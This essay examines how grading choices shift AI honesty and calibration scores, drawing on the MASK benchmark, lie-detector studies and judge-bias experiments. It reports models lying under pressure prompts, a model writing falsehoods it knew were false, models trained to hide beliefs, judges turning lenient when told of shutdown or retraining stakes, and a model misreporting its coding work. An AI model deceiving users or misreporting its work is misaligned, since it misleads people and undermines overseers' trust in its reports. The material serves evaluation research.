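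In the short list of four claims from the reply, only the one about the council's report is supported. If the grader counts the other three as false and interprets "probably" as 0.75, the average Brier score depends on which claims the hedge covers. If it covers only the first claim and the rest count as certain, the scores are 0.56, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.64. If it covers all four, the average is 0.44. The narrow interpretation can also be more lenient. If the last three claims had all been true, it would have given an average of 0.14 and the broad one 0.19.

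The experiments on hedges mostly avoid the problem of working out what a hedge covers, because they use single sentences or short answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* comes closer to it, since its method splits a response into assertions and uses a model judge to rate how decisive the wording is. The judge has to decide which assertions a hedge covers, but the rule it applies isn't visible. Splitting the answer before rating its confidence makes that decision harder, because an extracted claim such as "Bike lanes made cycling safer in similar towns" is separated from the "probably" in the original answer.

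### Sentences without a hedge

Most sentences in AI answers contain no hedge, so the confidence score a grader gives unhedged sentences can affect the result more than any other grading choice. In the study by Yeh and colleagues, the judge is instructed to score them "towards 100". Kent took a similar view of flat statements in intelligence reports, such as the length of a runway in an aerial photograph. But Kent's analysts were supposed to qualify anything less certain, and language models follow no such convention.

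*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives the accuracy of answers from a Qwen model and a Llama model, grouped by wording:

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No hedge word | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

Answers without a hedge were less accurate than those the models explicitly called confident. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found a similar error rate, 40.2 percent, for unhedged answers to questions that sometimes left out necessary context. Of all the wrong answers, 75.3 percent had no hedge.

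If a grader treats those unhedged answers as 100 percent confident, their average Brier score is 0.40. At 80 percent it is 0.28, and at 60 percent it is 0.24. The 60 percent figure matches the answers' accuracy, but a grader who sets confidence that way will find every model well calibrated. The confidence level has to reflect how readers understand the answer. A person who says a shop closes at six isn't claiming to be infallible, so a figure a little below 100 percent is easier to defend than 100. Leaving unhedged sentences out would be worse, since it would exempt most of the errors.

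### Bins

Many studies report expected calibration error in place of the Brier score. The grader sorts claims into bins by confidence, such as 70 to 80 percent, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of claims that are true:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

The width of the bins matters because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a table gives "probably" 0.72 and "likely" 0.78, and a model uses each for 100 claims. If 82 of the "probably" claims and 68 of the "likely" claims are true, the model is using the weaker word for the claims that are true more often. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so the calibration error is zero. With bins half as wide, the two words fall into separate bins and the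 error is 0.10.

Tao, Dong and colleagues got similar results with ten equal bins and with bins that adapt to the data. The choice of bins therefore probably matters less in large studies than the choice of table or the treatment of unhedged sentences. A grader who uses a fixed table can also avoid binning by giving each phrase its own group.

Terranova and colleagues instead spread each hedged answer over several bins according to its Beta distribution. This accounts for vagueness but also counts it as error. If every answer had a hedge with α = 3 and β = 1, and 75 percent of the answers were true, the average confidence would exactly match the accuracy. The calibration error would still be about 0.15, because much of the distribution falls in bins well above or below 75 percent.

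### Asking the model for a number

If the model had to state a probability for each claim, the grader would avoid nearly all of these decisions. But the number may not match the confidence that the prose conveys. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it answered in words, and in 80 percent when it chose a number on a scale.

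Tao, Dong and colleagues could compare the two on the same answers, because their prompt asked for both hedged prose and a number. They removed the number before the judge rated the prose. These are the calibration errors for five of the 80 models:

| Model | Stated number | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.782 | 0.298 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.498 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Grok 3 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
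| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.055 | 0.094 |

Prose did better on average across all 80, but mainly because of weak models. The judge also tended to give low confidence to answers that ignored the instructions, and many of these were wrong, which made small models' prose look more informative than it was. The two errors are closer for the stronger models in the table, but the number and the prose may still have disagreed on particular answers, since quite different sets of confidences can have the same calibration error.

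Results also vary with the questions. Tao, Yeh and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's numerical confidence ratings had a lower calibration error than its hedged prose on SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions (0.29 against 0.34). On two easier sets, the prose had the lower error, by about 0.1. Terranova and colleagues found that numerical ratings were the worst calibrated of all the signals they compared, and that models tended to give multiples of five. They tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

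Stronger models translate consistently between words and numbers. Petridis and colleagues asked each model to describe a number with a phrase, then asked it separately what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B missed by 27.7, which is worse than the 25 points expected from answering 50 every time. But a consistent model can still mislead people. Most of the models attached higher numbers to words like "unlikely" than people do, so a patient who hears that side effects are "unlikely" may infer a smaller risk than the number the model would give.

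Showing the number to the user reduces this mismatch. When Wintle and colleagues printed the official range in brackets after each phrase, the overlap with readers' own ranges rose from 32 to 66 percent. A link to a table or a pop-up note raised it only to about 40 percent, and about half the people given one of these never used it. If the model gives its number only to the grader, users must rely on the prose, and a good calibration score for the number is weak evidence that the prose will not mislead them.

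## What the model believed, and how non-answers are counted

To call an answer dishonest, a grader has to interpret both what the answer asserted and what the model believed. Suppose the bike-lane system consistently answers "18 percent", the police figure, when someone asks it neutrally about injuries. It may have lied in its original reply, but only if that reply asserted that injuries fell by about 30 percent, rather than just reporting the council's figure.

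### How MASK works

Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, both measure dishonesty with MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues. It contains 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are public. Each item goes through these steps:

1. The item fixes a proposition with one open value. The value can be a number, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, or a yes or no, such as whether that rate was above 5 percent.
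2. The model receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state a false value. The prompt might ask for a press statement, or for the rest of a draft that already contains a falsehood.
3. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as its belief.
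4. A model judge reads each reply and records which value of the proposition it commits to, if any.
5. A program compares the value stated under pressure with the believed value. The item counts as a lie if they differ and as honest if they match. If the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief, the item counts as neither.

Each MASK item fixes the proposition in advance, so nobody can choose the claims after reading the reply. This removes much of the freedom that claim extraction allows. But it also means MASK misses any lie the same reply contains about something else.

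The judge still has to interpret the reply. Under Ren and colleagues' rules, "some people say" commits the model to nothing, while "all scientific evidence indicates" commits it to a value. "The council's report says" falls between them. If the model believes the police figure, its reply counts as a lie when the judge records 30 percent, but only as evasive when the judge records no value.

To test the judges, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand. Their labels matched the automated pipeline's in 86.4 percent of cases, so about 20 differed. Random errors would mostly cancel out in an average over 1,500 items, but errors that favour one model's writing style would not. Roughly five examples per model are too few to reveal errors of that kind.

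As a second check, Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's replies with a question designed to remove the pressure, then compared its admissions of lying with the pipeline's labels. Excluding evasive replies, the two agreed in 83.6 percent of cases. This is fairly good evidence that most of the "lies" were statements GPT-4o would disown when not under pressure.

The rates of lying don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use, because contributors looked for prompts that would make models lie. The benchmark's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *MASK*, lists seven models that the contributors wrote prompts against, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1. Four of the seven also appear in the published results, where they may look worse than models the contributors didn't write prompts against.

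### How evasion raises the score

The headline figure is

honesty score = 1 − P(lie)

where P(lie) is the share of all items on which the model lied. An evasive reply therefore improves the score as much as an honest one, and so does a missing belief. This table gives results for five of the models that Ren and colleagues tested, in percent. The last column leaves out every item that was neither honest nor a lie.

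| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Honest, out of honest and lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 32.9 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 18.4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have nearly the same honesty score, but Claude gave more than twice as many honest answers. It was the most honest model by that count, and even so it was explicitly honest on fewer than half of the items. (The text of the paper puts the maximum at 46 percent, slightly below the 47.6 in its full results.)

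Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least of all the models tested. It also held accurate beliefs on only 23 percent of items, and it gave an honest answer about as often as a lie. Removing the non-answers from the denominator reverses its position relative to Claude:

- Llama 3.2 1B: 13.9 / (13.9 + 13.1) = 51.5 percent
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 47.6 / (47.6 + 26.6) = 64.2 percent

A reader proposed this second measure under the LessWrong forum post where Ren and colleagues announced the benchmark. One of the researchers replied that a model that always evades tells no outright lies, so its lying rate should be zero. The researcher also worried that dropping different items for each model would make comparisons unfair. Both points are reasonable, and the reader's measure has another weakness. A model that evades 98 questions, answers one honestly and lies on one would get the same score as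 one that answers 50 honestly and lies on 50.

But the researcher also acknowledged that MASK counts lies of omission as evasion, so a reply that leaves out the decisive fact in order to mislead gets the same score as a polite refusal to comment. A model that never commits to anything scores 100 percent. The other scoring rules in use treat non-answers differently. In the comparison of training methods by Amatya and colleagues, a response without any claims scored zero.

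The choice also affects the benchmark's best-known finding, that models trained with more computing power tend to be less honest (rank correlation −0.60). Small models often have no consistent belief, which helps their honesty scores. When Ren and colleagues excluded items on which the model had no consistent belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative. They are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

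Researchers sometimes use "honesty" to name different measures. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tried to make models more honest by adjusting their internal activity as the models generated text. They report that Llama 3.1 8B's honesty on MASK rose from 20.8 to 38.0 percent. Ren and colleagues gave the unadjusted model an honesty score of 76.5 but an explicit honesty rate of 18.8, so Góral and colleagues almost certainly measured explicit honesty. A model can improve on that measure by honestly answering questions it used to evade, without lying less.

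A model's measured lying rate also depends on how many times the grader asks. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied at least once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.6 to 42.1 percent, and Llama 3.2 1B's rose from 13.1 to 35.8 percent.

### Scores since 2025

Those figures are out of date, since they describe models from early 2025 or before. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 private items, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score is 72.3, or 82.1 when it reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 with reasoning, and the highest score is 96.3. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports 95.4 percent for that model and 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores don't rise with every release; Claude Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate in September 2026.

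A score of 96 means that the model lied on 4 percent of the items, but the other 96 percent includes items where it evaded the question or had no belief to report. Scale Labs reports that models typically evade or lack a belief on about 25 to 35 percent of items. If that also holds for the leading models, they were explicitly honest on roughly 61 to 71 percent.

xAI's results are harder to compare, because the company changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives lying rates of 43 percent for Grok 4 and 49 percent for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27 percent on a "modified version" of the questions but doesn't explain the modification. It sets this beside a rate of 43 percent for Grok 4, the same as in the earlier card, so the comparison may mix results from two versions of the test.

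xAI then changed what counts as a lie. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* uses a measure called MASK-Rectified, which exempts replies in which the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. Grok 4.5 had a lying rate of 0.67 percent on this measure, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6. xAI reports both models only under the new rule, so readers can't tell from these figures how much of the fall from 27 percent came from better behaviour and how much from the exemption.

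*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, reports that the company's 2025 framework required a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK before xAI would deploy a model. Grok 4.1's rate of 49 percent was barely within that limit, and the sampling error alone is around three points either way with about 1,000 questions. The same post reports that Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, came out a week after the framework with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that few people would use it as a general assistant.

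### Role-play and changed beliefs

xAI has a reasonable argument for exempting role-play. MASK's definition of lying requires an intention that the receiver believe the false statement, and an actor on stage has no such intention. Ren and colleagues don't check for this intention in each reply. They tried to build it into the prompts instead, by excluding obvious fiction and choosing situations in which someone could use the output to deceive people.

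Pressure often works by giving the model a role to play. Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5.1, steered by a system prompt, wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but judged them "low-harm". Anthropic counts these replies as dishonest, while a judge applying xAI's rule might excuse some of them as role-play. The model's awareness that it is playing a role is a poor test, since a con artist is also aware of playing one. It matters more whether the reader can tell, and someone who sees the reply without the system prompt may not be able to.

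A pressure prompt could also change what the model believes. MASK measures the belief in a separate conversation, so it can't detect a change that happens only under pressure. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by rejecting prompts that claim "new evidence" for the false value. Claude Mythos 5.1's reasoning suggests that it kept its belief under pressure in those cases, but many evaluators don't have access to a model's reasoning.

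The consistency check also shouldn't be too lax or too strict. A lax check may count a repeated guess as a belief. A strict one finds fewer beliefs and therefore fewer lies, which makes models look more honest. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, mentions that a public software version of MASK applied a stricter check than the original until users reported the problem. The benchmark has no belief questions for 274 of the 1,000 public items. For these, the prompt states the facts, and the grader assumes that the model believes them.

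### Lie detectors and verified beliefs

A reliable lie detector would let graders independently check these assumptions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested how close current methods come to one. They define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, and they require the model to know it is lying in the same conversation.

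This definition differs from MASK's in three ways. It doesn't require intent to deceive. It requires the statement to be false, so the railway clerk who tries to mislead a traveller but names the right platform by mistake would be lying under MASK's definition but not this one. And a belief the model expresses in another conversation isn't enough, although that is the only kind MASK measures.

Researchers usually test lie detectors on models they have trained to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues point out that such a model may not be lying. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it or learned the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of these models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

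The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify. Each model in one group secretly assumed that the user was a particular gender, either female or male. When a user asked a model that assumed "female" to translate a story about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender, but it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this. The translation is better evidence of belief than a repeated answer, because the model used the information without being asked about it.

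Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors: a model judge that read the reasoning, two that used the model's internal activity, and one that used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the specially trained models, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, while the judge scored 0.82.

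That last result probably makes the judge look better than it is, because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favored a detector that reads reasoning. They acknowledge that the problem is partly circular, since proving that a model secretly believes something already requires a way of detecting its lies. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A grader who reports a lie on MASK has therefore shown that the model contradicted its own neutral answers, which is useful but weaker than showing that the model knew its statement was false.

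### Scoring abstentions on factual questions

The problem of non-answers is simpler in tests of factual questions, which don't put pressure on the model or require establishing what it believes. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test on which Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, uses the same three categories. Its score subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero.

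Graders who use three labels can still score the same answers in several ways. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 60 right. The second answers 50, gets 45 right and abstains on the rest.

| Scoring rule | Answers everything | Often abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 60% | 45% |
| Correct, out of questions attempted | 60% | 90% |
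| Correct minus incorrect | 20 | 40 |

The first model scores higher if abstentions are included in the denominator, and the second scores higher if they are excluded. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer also puts the second model ahead. If the penalty is k points instead, the scores are 60 − 40k and 45 − 5k. They are equal when k is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the first model is ahead when k is smaller.

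The penalty also determines when a model should guess. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile when

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience, it should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of three points, only when it is more than 75 percent sure. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz. A model can adjust its caution sensibly only if it knows the penalty, so a test that keeps the penalty secret partly measures whether the developer guessed it.

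Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 would score higher if there were no penalty for wrong answers, while a penalty of two or three points for each would give Mythos 5 a clearer lead.

The grader has to recognise an abstention before any of these rules can apply. "I don't know" is easy to classify. But if the bike-lane system had replied, "It's hard to say, but injuries seem to have fallen since the lanes opened", one grader might record an abstention on whether the lanes made cycling safer, and another might record a hesitant yes. The controlled study found no effect, so under AA-Omniscience's rule the first grader would give the reply zero and the second would deduct a point.

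## How far a motivated grader can move the score

A grader can make a reasonable decision at every step and still reach a score that another reasonable grader would reject. Grader latitude is the range of scores that defensible grading choices can produce for the same answers. It causes the most trouble when the grader is motivated, meaning that they gain from a particular score.

### Two gradings of the bike-lane answer

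Suppose the council that built the bike lanes hires one grader, and a group that wants them removed hires another. Both graders know all the facts, and neither lies about them. The council's grader is lenient and the group's grader is strict:

| Words in the reply | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably, yes." | Skips it as an opinion | "The lanes made cycling safer." Unsupported, because the controlled study found no effect |
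| "The council's report says injuries fell by about 30 percent" | "The report puts the fall at about 30 percent." True, because the report gives 27 | "Injuries fell by about 30 percent." Unsupported, because police records show 18 |
| "most residents support the lanes" | "Most residents support the lanes." True, because 52 percent of respondents do | The same claim. Unsupported, because the respondents volunteered |
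| "Similar towns have seen the same effect." | "Injuries fell in similar towns." True, because they fell in three of five | "Bike lanes made cycling safer in similar towns." Unsupported, because the figures don't show the cause |

The lenient grader finds three claims and marks all of them true. The strict grader finds four and marks none of them supported.

The lenient grader can defend every choice. "Probably" marks the first sentence as a judgement, and Claimify also drops speculation. The second sentence, read literally, is only about what the report contains, and 27 is about 30. The survey is the only evidence of what residents think, and 52 percent is more than half. "Similar towns" doesn't have to mean every similar town, and injuries fell in most of them.

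The strict grader's choices are just as easy to defend. The user asked whether the lanes made cycling safer, so a grader who skips "Probably, yes" ignores the reply's answer to the question. The reply also implies that the council's figure is right. People who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and 52 percent is close enough to half that this difference could erase the majority. "The same effect" means an effect of the lanes, but injuries elsewhere could have fallen for other reasons.

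If the lenient grader adopted the strict choices one at a time, in table order, precision would fall from 3/3 to 3/4, 2/4, 1/4 and then 0/4. Each step would lower it by 25 percentage points, and none would look strange by itself.

The calibration score varies as widely. If unhedged claims count as certain and "probably" counts as 0.75, the lenient grader's list has a perfect Brier score of 0. If unsupported claims also count as false, the strict grader's list scores 0.89, close to the worst possible score of 1.

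Neither grader is entirely consistent. The lenient one reads the sentence about the report literally but accepts a survey of volunteers as evidence about "most residents". The strict one lists what a typical reader would infer but leaves out the "probably" that the same reader would notice. Holding each grader to one principle throughout would bring the two scores closer.

The bike-lane reply is unusually ambiguous, so most answers will have a narrower range. The range for a whole test also depends on whether the grader can choose a new rule for each answer. Let s(a, r) be the score of answer a under rule r. A grader who picks the most favourable rule every time can report

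average over answers of [max over rules of s(a, r)]

A grader who has to apply one rule to the whole test can report at most

max over rules of [average over answers of s(a, r)]

A grader who must apply one rule to every answer can never move the score further than a grader who can switch rules between answers. Suppose a test has two answers, and one rule scores them 1 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 1. Either rule gives an average of 0.5, so a grader who must keep to one cannot move the score. A grader who can switch can report an average of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the instructions are vague, a grader may switch without noticing.

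### Choosing among 64 settings

Even a grader who applies the same rules to every answer can choose which rules to apply. Here are six choices, each with two defensible options:

- count hedged sentences or skip them
- list implied claims or only stated ones
- split sentences finely or coarsely
- keep irrelevant claims or remove them
- check claims against Wikipedia or the open web
- score answers without claims as zero or leave them out

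Six two-way choices give 2⁶, or 64, settings. If the 64 scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best would lie about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a standard deviation of 3 points, selection alone would raise the score by about 7 points, and the best and worst settings would be about 14 points apart. Trying only eight settings would give most of that gain, since the best of them would lie about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on average.

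Real settings are correlated, because they score the same answers and share most of their rules. Two settings that differ only in how they treat irrelevant claims will agree about everything else. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is

2.3 × √(1 − ρ)

standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 1, so the gain in the example would be 3 points instead of 7.

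But correlation also makes the best setting easier to find. If each choice raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount regardless of the others, the grader can test the six choices separately instead of running all 64 combinations. Six choices worth 2 points each would put the best setting 12 points above the worst. Some choices, such as the body of evidence, can be worth far more than 2 points.

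### Language models as annotators

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, then run statistics on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much freedom this gives a researcher. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, such as identifying a text's political ideology or stance. They collected 13 million labels using 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one the reference labels supported.

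The researchers distinguish two quantities:

- *Risk* is the probability of a wrong conclusion when someone picks a reasonable setting at random.
- *Feasibility* is whether at least one reasonable setting produces the particular wrong conclusion that someone wants.

Risk, the share of conclusions that were wrong by accident, was about 31 percent with the best models tested and half with the smallest. Feasibility, which measures what a motivated researcher could achieve, was much higher. Where there was no real effect, some combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result for 94.4 percent of hypotheses. Where there was a real effect, a researcher could hide it in 98.1 percent of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3 percent.

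A low error rate is a poor guide to how easily someone could manipulate the result. Suppose each setting has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly giving the conclusion a researcher wants. A researcher who can try 64 settings then has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96 percent, chance of getting that conclusion at least once. Correlation between settings would lower that chance.

Baumann and colleagues also found that accidental errors were more likely when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where error rates approached 70 percent. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation they could explain, so careful wording offers little protection. The risk of error also did not correlate with how well human annotators agreed on a task, so high human agreement does not prove that a grader's results are sound.

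The figures come from social-science tasks and don't carry over directly to honesty scores. Each conclusion was a yes or no that depended on a significance threshold, and such a conclusion is easier to reverse than a twenty-point difference between two models. In the feasibility figures, the researcher could also pick any of the 18 models, and a reader might well question a result that depended on the weakest. On the other hand, the models in the study chose from fixed labels, whereas a grader of free-form answers also decides what the claims are. Honesty evaluations can have thresholds too, such as the limit on lying that Grok 4.1 barely met.

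### Kurzweil's predictions

People can use the same freedom without software. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil filled a chapter of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with predictions about life in 2009. After that year, he reported that 102 of 108 had been correct. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he called 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years.

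Kurzweil (2010) then published a longer review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, which counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and classed 127 as correct or essentially correct. Even the person who made the predictions could divide them up in more than one way, and his success rate fell from 94 to 86 percent between the two reviews.

Other graders were much less generous. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 assessments of them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. Even if every undecided verdict had been in Kurzweil's favor, he would have scored 54 percent. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, rated only 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or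 weakly false.

Much of the gap comes from disagreement over what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players as pins, and he objected to using "today's marketing categories" to decide what a personal computer is. He also defended a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, saying that most chips of certain types, such as image sensors, were built that way. IEEE Spectrum replied that three-dimensional chips were still a niche product, citing a forecast that they would make up only about 6 percent of the chip market outside memory even in 2015.

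Kurzweil accused his critics of interpreting his words too narrowly, but he used a narrow reading himself when it helped him. When critics marked as false his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye, he answered that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. IEEE Spectrum criticizes him for combining loose and literal readings, as the lenient grader of the bike-lane reply does.

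The volunteers' scores aren't a neutral standard either. Armstrong told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous, and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected from it. Those rules are strict, although he also allowed two extra years for each prediction to come true. The volunteers had to decide what words like "many" and "routinely" meant.

Only the first group was told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours. Without that instruction, a grader might mark a true statement false because they had marked the previous one false. The difference between 42 and 30 percent may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the graders.

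How to split the predictions was also open to dispute. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one out of two. But several readers argued about whether the second part was a prediction at all, since it hardly adds anything to the first. A grader who treated both parts as a single prediction could give him zero out of one.

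These differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap between 94 and 42 percent came from Kurzweil's interest in the result. Self-interest is the simplest explanation for his mixture of loose and literal readings, but he may sincerely have meant what he later said he meant.

### Judges told the stakes

A model judge has no book to sell, but its instructions can still tilt its verdicts. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave three judges the same 1,520 responses and asked whether each was safe. Some were clearly harmless, some were openly harmful, and others were borderline, such as an accurate account of dangerous chemical reactions that left out the safety warnings. The judges saw every response under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and each of the others added a sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that had written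 the response:

- low scores would lead to retraining
- low scores would lead to permanent shutdown
- high scores would lead to release to millions of users

The researchers collected 18,240 judgments. The largest change came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It labeled 33.1 percent of the borderline responses in one set unsafe with neutral instructions, but only 23.3 percent when told that high scores would lead to release. That is a fall of 9.8 points, or about 15 responses out of 150. The direction is surprising because the prospect of millions of users is a reason to be stricter.

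In 58 of 72 comparisons with the neutral instructions, the verdicts were more lenient or unchanged. Gupta and colleagues calculate that a count this high would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. That overstates the evidence, because at least three of the 58 showed no change and the comparisons aren't independent. Each neutral result is the baseline for three comparisons, so one unusually strict baseline makes all three look lenient.

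The effect didn't grow with the stakes either. The same DeepSeek judge became 7.1 points more lenient about borderline responses when low scores meant retraining, but only 2.3 points when they meant shutdown. Still, all three judges became more lenient about these responses whichever sentence was added, by 2.3 to 9.8 points. This is fairly good evidence of a real but uneven bias.

A reviewer would have trouble detecting such a shift in the score. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and researchers who searched 4,560 of these texts found no reference to retraining, shutdown, release or the stakes in general.

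The experiment concerned safety verdicts, so the same numbers may not apply to honesty. But it shows that a developer could bias a judge without choosing a favourable rule, or even meaning to. For example, to explain the task, an engineer might mention in the judge's instructions that the results will decide whether a model is released.

### From latitude to biased scores

The case for distrusting a motivated grader's score rests on four premises:

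1. The answers have several defensible readings, and these lead to different scores.
2. The grader can choose among them after seeing the results.
3. The grader has an interest in a particular score.
4. Nobody outside can check the choice.

If all four hold, published scores will tend to err in the grader's favour, even if the grader is honest. A developer who gets a disappointing score may look for mistakes in the grading and find real ones. If the same developer accepts a pleasing score without checking it, the corrections will all raise scores.

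The first premise has the most supporting evidence. A grader's choices about splitting, evidence, hedges and abstentions can each change a score by several points, and sometimes by much more.

The second premise is harder to establish, because graders seldom publish the settings they tried and rejected. It may also be stronger than necessary. A developer who knows its model hedges a lot can predict that skipping hedged sentences will improve the score, and can write that rule before running the test. Fixing the rules early prevents a search through 64 settings, but the developer can still make an informed guess about which rules will favor its model.

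As for the third premise, developers publish honesty scores when they release a model, and a good score helps to sell it. Critics and competitors can benefit from a bad one. If the premise fails, accidental error remains, and Baumann and colleagues found it to be fairly common.

The fourth premise varies most from case to case. Anyone could buy Kurzweil's book and regrade his predictions, but outsiders can't regrade an evaluation that uses private questions and unpublished answers.

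Evaluations mostly compare models, and a grader's bias can distort the comparison if it affects the models unequally. If the grader is 10 points too generous to both models, the difference between them is still correct, but the effect of a grading rule often depends on how a model writes. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, of which 70 are true. The first hedges 20 of its 30 false claims and none of its true ones, and the second never hedges. If the grader counts every claim, both score 70 percent. If the grader skips hedged claims as opinion, the first scores 70/80, or 87.5 percent, and the second still scores 70 percent, so applying the same rule to both creates a gap of 17.5 points.

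A published example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). HealthBench grades answers to health questions against lists of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers at the same rate:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
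|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

GPT-6 Astra, the new model, comes third before the adjustment and first after it. The adjustment is sensible, since padding an answer shouldn't raise its score, and OpenAI publishes both columns so that readers can judge. But the choice of procedure decided which model came first, even though every model went through the same one.

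Large differences between models often survive any reasonable choice about how to grade. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Small changes to a grader's wording are unlikely to produce a fourfold difference. But many of the differences that developers and researchers report are only a few points, and those may not survive a different grading choice.

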